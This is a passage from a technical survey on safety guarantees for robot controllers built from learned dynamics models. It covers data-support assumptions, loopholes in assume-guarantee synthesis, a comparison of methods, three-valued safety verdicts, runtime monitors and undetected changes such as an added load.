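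On the original cambered road, the recordings end 2 metres from the centre and the ditches begin at 3 metres, so every supported state is safe. The while-supported claim is therefore true for every policy, and proving it requires no model. A robot at 1.9 metres that steers fully outwards is at least 2.53 metres from the centre after one step. If the same dynamics continue beyond the strip, it is in the ditch a step later. The while-supported claim is still true because the robot left the data before it entered the ditch. The full claim is false for this robot because *supp* fails before *goal* becomes true.

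The same thing happens with any data set that contains no accidents. If all the recorded states are safe and D contains no obstacle, as in Robey and colleagues' method, the while-supported claim gives no information about the controller.

Researchers in *reactive synthesis*, who generate controllers automatically from logical formulas, have long known about this problem. They usually ask for a controller that satisfies "assumption → guarantee", which is also true when the assumption is false. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare such a controller to a coach who promises to win a match provided no player gets injured, and who can keep the promise by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

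Synthesis tools do find such loopholes. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example with two robots in a maze of six cells. One had to keep visiting two corners, on the assumption that the other would keep visiting the two remaining corners and so clear the passage between them. A standard tool produced a strategy in which the first robot stays forever where the other needs to go. This makes the assumption false, so the strategy counts as correct although neither robot does its job.

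The tool worked with *GR(1)*, a widely used class of formulas for which synthesis is comparatively fast. As Bloem and colleagues explain, GR(1) synthesis uses a stricter form of the implication for safety conditions, in which the controller must respect its safety guarantees at least as long as the safety assumptions hold. The while-supported claim has this form. A robot that hits the furniture at step 3 and slides off the carpet at step 10 satisfies "if always supported, then always safe" because it eventually leaves the carpet, but it violates the while-supported claim because it crashed before leaving. The stricter form still allows a robot to leave the carpet first and crash afterwards.

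*Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes a test for loopholes. The engineer adds a guarantee that nothing can satisfy, so that the controller can win only by breaking an assumption, and then looks for positions from which the controller still wins. If the assumption is that the robot stays supported, the controller on the cambered road wins from every starting position. Even from the centre line, with every error pushing the robot back, full outward steering takes it out of the strip in six steps.

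*Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) calls an assumption *ensurable* if no strategy of the controller can falsify it. Staying in the data is not ensurable, because the controller can steer the system out of it. Majumdar and colleagues instead require that the assumption can still come true after every finite stretch of a run. For data support, this resembles the guarantee of a Lyapunov density model, that some sequence of controls always keeps the system among state-action pairs where the data is dense. But the controller may not use that sequence. The full claim rules this out by making support part of what the controller must guarantee.

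*Contract-based design* draws the same line between the parts of a system. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) defines a contract as a set of assumptions, which a component's surroundings must fulfil, together with a guarantee, which the component must provide. A learned model and a planner could have these contracts:

- Model: if a query lies in D, the prediction is within ε of the real next state.
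- Planner: if all earlier predictions were within ε, the next query lies in D and its state is safe.

If the robot starts in R₀, each contract provides what the other needs at the next step. The contracts also show which component to fix after a failure: the planner if the robot leaves D although every prediction was within ε, or the model if the error exceeds ε inside D.

### The methods side by side

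The table gives each method's strongest claim, using the numbers above. "Learned" means that a network was trained to satisfy the claim but has not been proven to do so.

| Method | Counts as supported | Horizon | Accuracy premise | Probability ranges over | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Chou | no check | length of the plan | none | none | 1 |
| Vaisi and colleagues; Samanipour and Poonawala | a region chosen in advance | unlimited | none | none | 1 |
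| Castañeda and colleagues | latent states like those in the demonstrations | unlimited | model right near the demonstrations | none | 1, learned |
| Seo and colleagues | pairs on which an ensemble agrees | almost unlimited | model right where the ensemble agrees | calibration sets and new familiar runs, for the detector only | 1, learned |
| *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* | pairs with little single-step doubt | about 100 steps | model close to the system in the certain set | runs of the model | 1, learned |
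| Abate and colleagues | region where a solver proved the error bound | while the run stays there | proved | none | 2 |
| *MOReL* | pairs on which four networks agree | discounted | predicted distribution within α of the real one | runs, through an average | a bound on reward |
| Kang and colleagues | pairs above a density threshold | unlimited without a discount | none for g, but density and G must be right | none | the *supp* part of 3 |
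| Knuth and colleagues | balls around training pairs | unlimited | three estimated constants are large enough | samples used for the estimates | 3, if corrected controls stay in D |
| Chou and colleagues | the same, with room for corrections | until the goal | up to five constants are large enough | samples used for the estimates | 3 |
| Robey and colleagues (2020) | balls around demonstrated states | unlimited | exact equations | none | 3 |
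| Berkenkamp and colleagues | no boundary, but a growing error bound | unlimited | limited kernel norm | measurement noise in the data | 3, without *supp* |
| Frauenknecht and colleagues | pairs with little disagreement relative to noise | N steps, then unlimited in the terminal set | average right, noise not understated | none, because the noise is bounded | 3 in theory, none as tested |

The methods that work from camera images provide guarantees only for the learned model, as does Dyna-SAuR, which controls a walking robot. Guarantees extend to the real system where its equations are known, or where the engineer makes an assumption about constants, norms or noise that the recorded data cannot confirm.

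The meaning of a failure probability depends on what it is taken over. Suppose two methods each allow a 1% chance of failure. If the 1% applies to each run separately and runs are independent, the chance of completing 100 runs without a failure may be as low as 37%. If it applies to an estimated constant, as in Knuth and colleagues' planner, it covers all 100 runs at once. For an operator with 100 robots that share one model, the first method allows occasional accidents, while the second carries a small risk of losing the whole fleet. Oh and colleagues' probability is taken over the possible systems that a Gaussian process could produce.

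### The case for calling the unknown unsafe

Treating departure from the training data as a violation makes staying within the data a requirement the controller must meet, rather than an assumption it could break. It also needs no new algorithm. Frauenknecht and colleagues point out that their planning problem differs from the standard one only in the certainty constraint, and Seo and colleagues reuse an existing Bellman equation with a different margin.

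Using one filter against collisions and another against leaving the data is not enough, because each can classify a state as safe when no action avoids both failures. For example, a robot may reach a fork in a corridor too fast to stop, with a locked glass door on the left and unrecorded floor on the right. It can avoid the door by going right and the unrecorded floor by going left, so each filter classifies the state as safe. Only a filter that treats both outcomes as unsafe would have required the robot to slow down earlier.

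The drawback is that once the robot is at the fork, the yes-or-no test gives no reason to prefer the floor on the right to the door, because the augmented unsafe set A⁺ contains both. Hitting the door will certainly do damage, whereas the floor may be safe. Dyna-SAuR's training gives a collision and a departure from the training data the same penalty.

When a robot has to choose between a collision and an unfamiliar state, UNISafe's choice could depend on κ, the arbitrary constant that scales the uncertainty margin. Suppose the collision has a margin of −0.5 and the other option exceeds the uncertainty threshold by 0.3. With κ = 1, the unfamiliar option scores −0.3, so the fallback, which maximises the margin, picks it. With κ = 2, that option scores −0.6, and the fallback picks the collision, even though κ has no effect on which states count as failures. Seo and colleagues' arm can avoid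 this choice by stopping, but some robots cannot stop.

### Safe, unsafe or unknown

A checker can sort starting states into three groups by running its computation twice. The first run counts departure from the training data as a failure and assumes worst-case model errors. The second counts departure as a success and assumes the errors most favorable to the robot. A starting state that passes the first run is *safe*. One that fails the second is *unsafe*, because no control could keep the robot from failing even with the most favorable errors. All other starting states are *unknown*.

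All three verdicts occur on the cambered road if the left ditch is moved to 1.8 metres, inside the recorded strip, and the right one stays at 3 metres. The robot may use any permitted steering.

| Start | With A⁺ | Three-valued verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m left | pass | safe | steering can overcome every permitted error |
| 1.5 m left | fail | unknown | the errors decide whether it reaches the ditch |
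| 1.78 m left | fail | unsafe | in the ditch by step 3, even with helpful errors |
| 2.2 m right | fail | unknown | no recordings |

The three failures call for different responses. At 1.78 metres, the operator should cut the power at once if the brakes can hold the robot. At 1.5 metres, a better model would help, since a perfect one would certify that start. At 2.2 metres, the operator needs recordings or an inspection of the surface. A plain "fail" might lead someone to redesign the controller when only data was missing, or to collect more data when the robot is about to crash.

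A state with the verdict "unknown" may be unsafe. For example, if the recorded dynamics continue to the right of the strip, even full steering cannot hold a robot at 2.2 metres, and new recordings there would probably change the verdict to "unsafe".

An operator has no time to interpret "unknown" when a safety filter acts twenty times a second, so the filter needs a default. Refusing is a sensible default when the robot still has a supported alternative. The extra verdict is more useful before the robot sets off, in the log afterwards, and in an emergency where every option fails the stricter test. The second run adds computation, and its "unsafe" verdict depends on the same accuracy premise as a "safe" verdict.

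### What a monitor can add

A *runtime monitor* checks during operation whether the premises still hold. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) describes one for robots that use a library of skills to carry out tasks. After each skill, or as soon as the surroundings change, the monitor compares what happened with the assumptions behind the plan.

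In one example, a robot has to drive from an assembly area to a loading area through an aisle. The plan assumes that an obstacle in the neighbouring walkway will stay there, but the obstacle moves into the aisle while the robot is still in the assembly area. The system relaxes the assumption to allow this movement and detects that the old skills no longer guarantee that the robot will complete the task. It then proposes a new skill that takes the robot through the walkway. If no new skill can repair the plan, the system reports that the task is unrecoverable.

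This recovery works because the robot's map remains valid after the violation. With learned dynamics, the robot can no longer assume that its model is accurate after a violation, and it would need that model to plan its recovery.

A monitor can check whether a proposed pair lies in D before the robot acts, and it can reject an unfamiliar control. But if a wrong prediction leads the robot to a state where every control is unfamiliar, the monitor can detect this only once the robot is there. It also can't measure the prediction error until the robot has moved. A fallback that relies on the same model may then make things worse, as feedback did for Knuth and colleagues' quadrotor.

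The fallback therefore has to work without the model, and it needs enough room. On the original road, no supported pair can lead to an offset of more than

1.2 × 2 + 0.3 + 0.05 = 2.75 metres.

A robot that has just left D is therefore still at least 25 centimetres from the ditch. It is safe if its brakes can stop it within that distance on any surface. This braking condition is a new assumption about the world outside D, but it is much weaker than an error bound for the whole region, and an engineer can test it on a few bad surfaces.

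Stopping the robot may be safe, but it abandons the task. Bloem and colleagues argue that a good controller should keep meeting its guarantees as well as possible after an assumption has failed. They describe a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals. If the specification says only that the assumptions imply the guarantees, the system could stop serving all planes when a 100th arrives. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (2026) presents a controller that estimates during operation which assumptions will hold and adapts to satisfy as many guarantees as it can. The controller relies on a known graph of possible moves, though, and a robot outside its training data has no reliable graph.

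The proof's conclusions can also reveal a false premise. Bloem and colleagues note that nobody can observe a violation of a requirement that something happens "eventually", because it might still happen later. A deadline makes a violation observable. Under the road proof's premises, a robot starting at 1.2 metres reaches the goal by step 18, so if it has not arrived by then, at least one premise is false.

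### Changes that the data support cannot show

Suppose the robot on the road picks up a crate, and the extra weight makes the slope increase its offset by a quarter at each step instead of a fifth. The real dynamics are now 1.25x + u. Every pair of offset and steering command still lies in D, but the model's error is now 0.05x, which exceeds the bound of 0.05 when the robot is more than 1 metre from the centre.

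The policy u = −0.24x kept the unloaded robot in [−1.25, 1.25] forever, but when the robot carries the crate, the offset grows by 1% per step under the same policy. If the robot picks up the crate at an offset of 0.9 metres, it drifts past 1 metre after eleven steps, and a monitor that compares each prediction with the outcome raises an alarm one step later. Full steering can hold the loaded robot at offsets of up to 1.2 metres, so it can still turn back.

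If the robot picks up the crate at 1.22 metres, the error monitor raises an alarm after one step, when the robot is at 1.232 metres. By then even full steering cannot keep it within the recorded strip, and it exits the strip fifteen steps later. The alarm gives it those fifteen steps to brake. A monitor that checked only the data support would not have raised an alarm until the robot left the strip.

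The crate example is another form of the coach's loophole. The robot made the accuracy premise false by picking up the crate, even though the premise looks like a fact about the world that no controller can change. A checker that treats "pick up" as a harmless command would miss this.

One remedy is to include the load in the state. If all the recordings come from an empty robot, lifting the crate then takes the robot outside D, so the augmented unsafe set rules out the lift. This works only for changes that the engineer foresaw and the robot can measure. If a tyre slowly loses air and no sensor measures the pressure, the prediction error may be the only warning, and it comes after the robot has made at least one move that the certificate did not cover.
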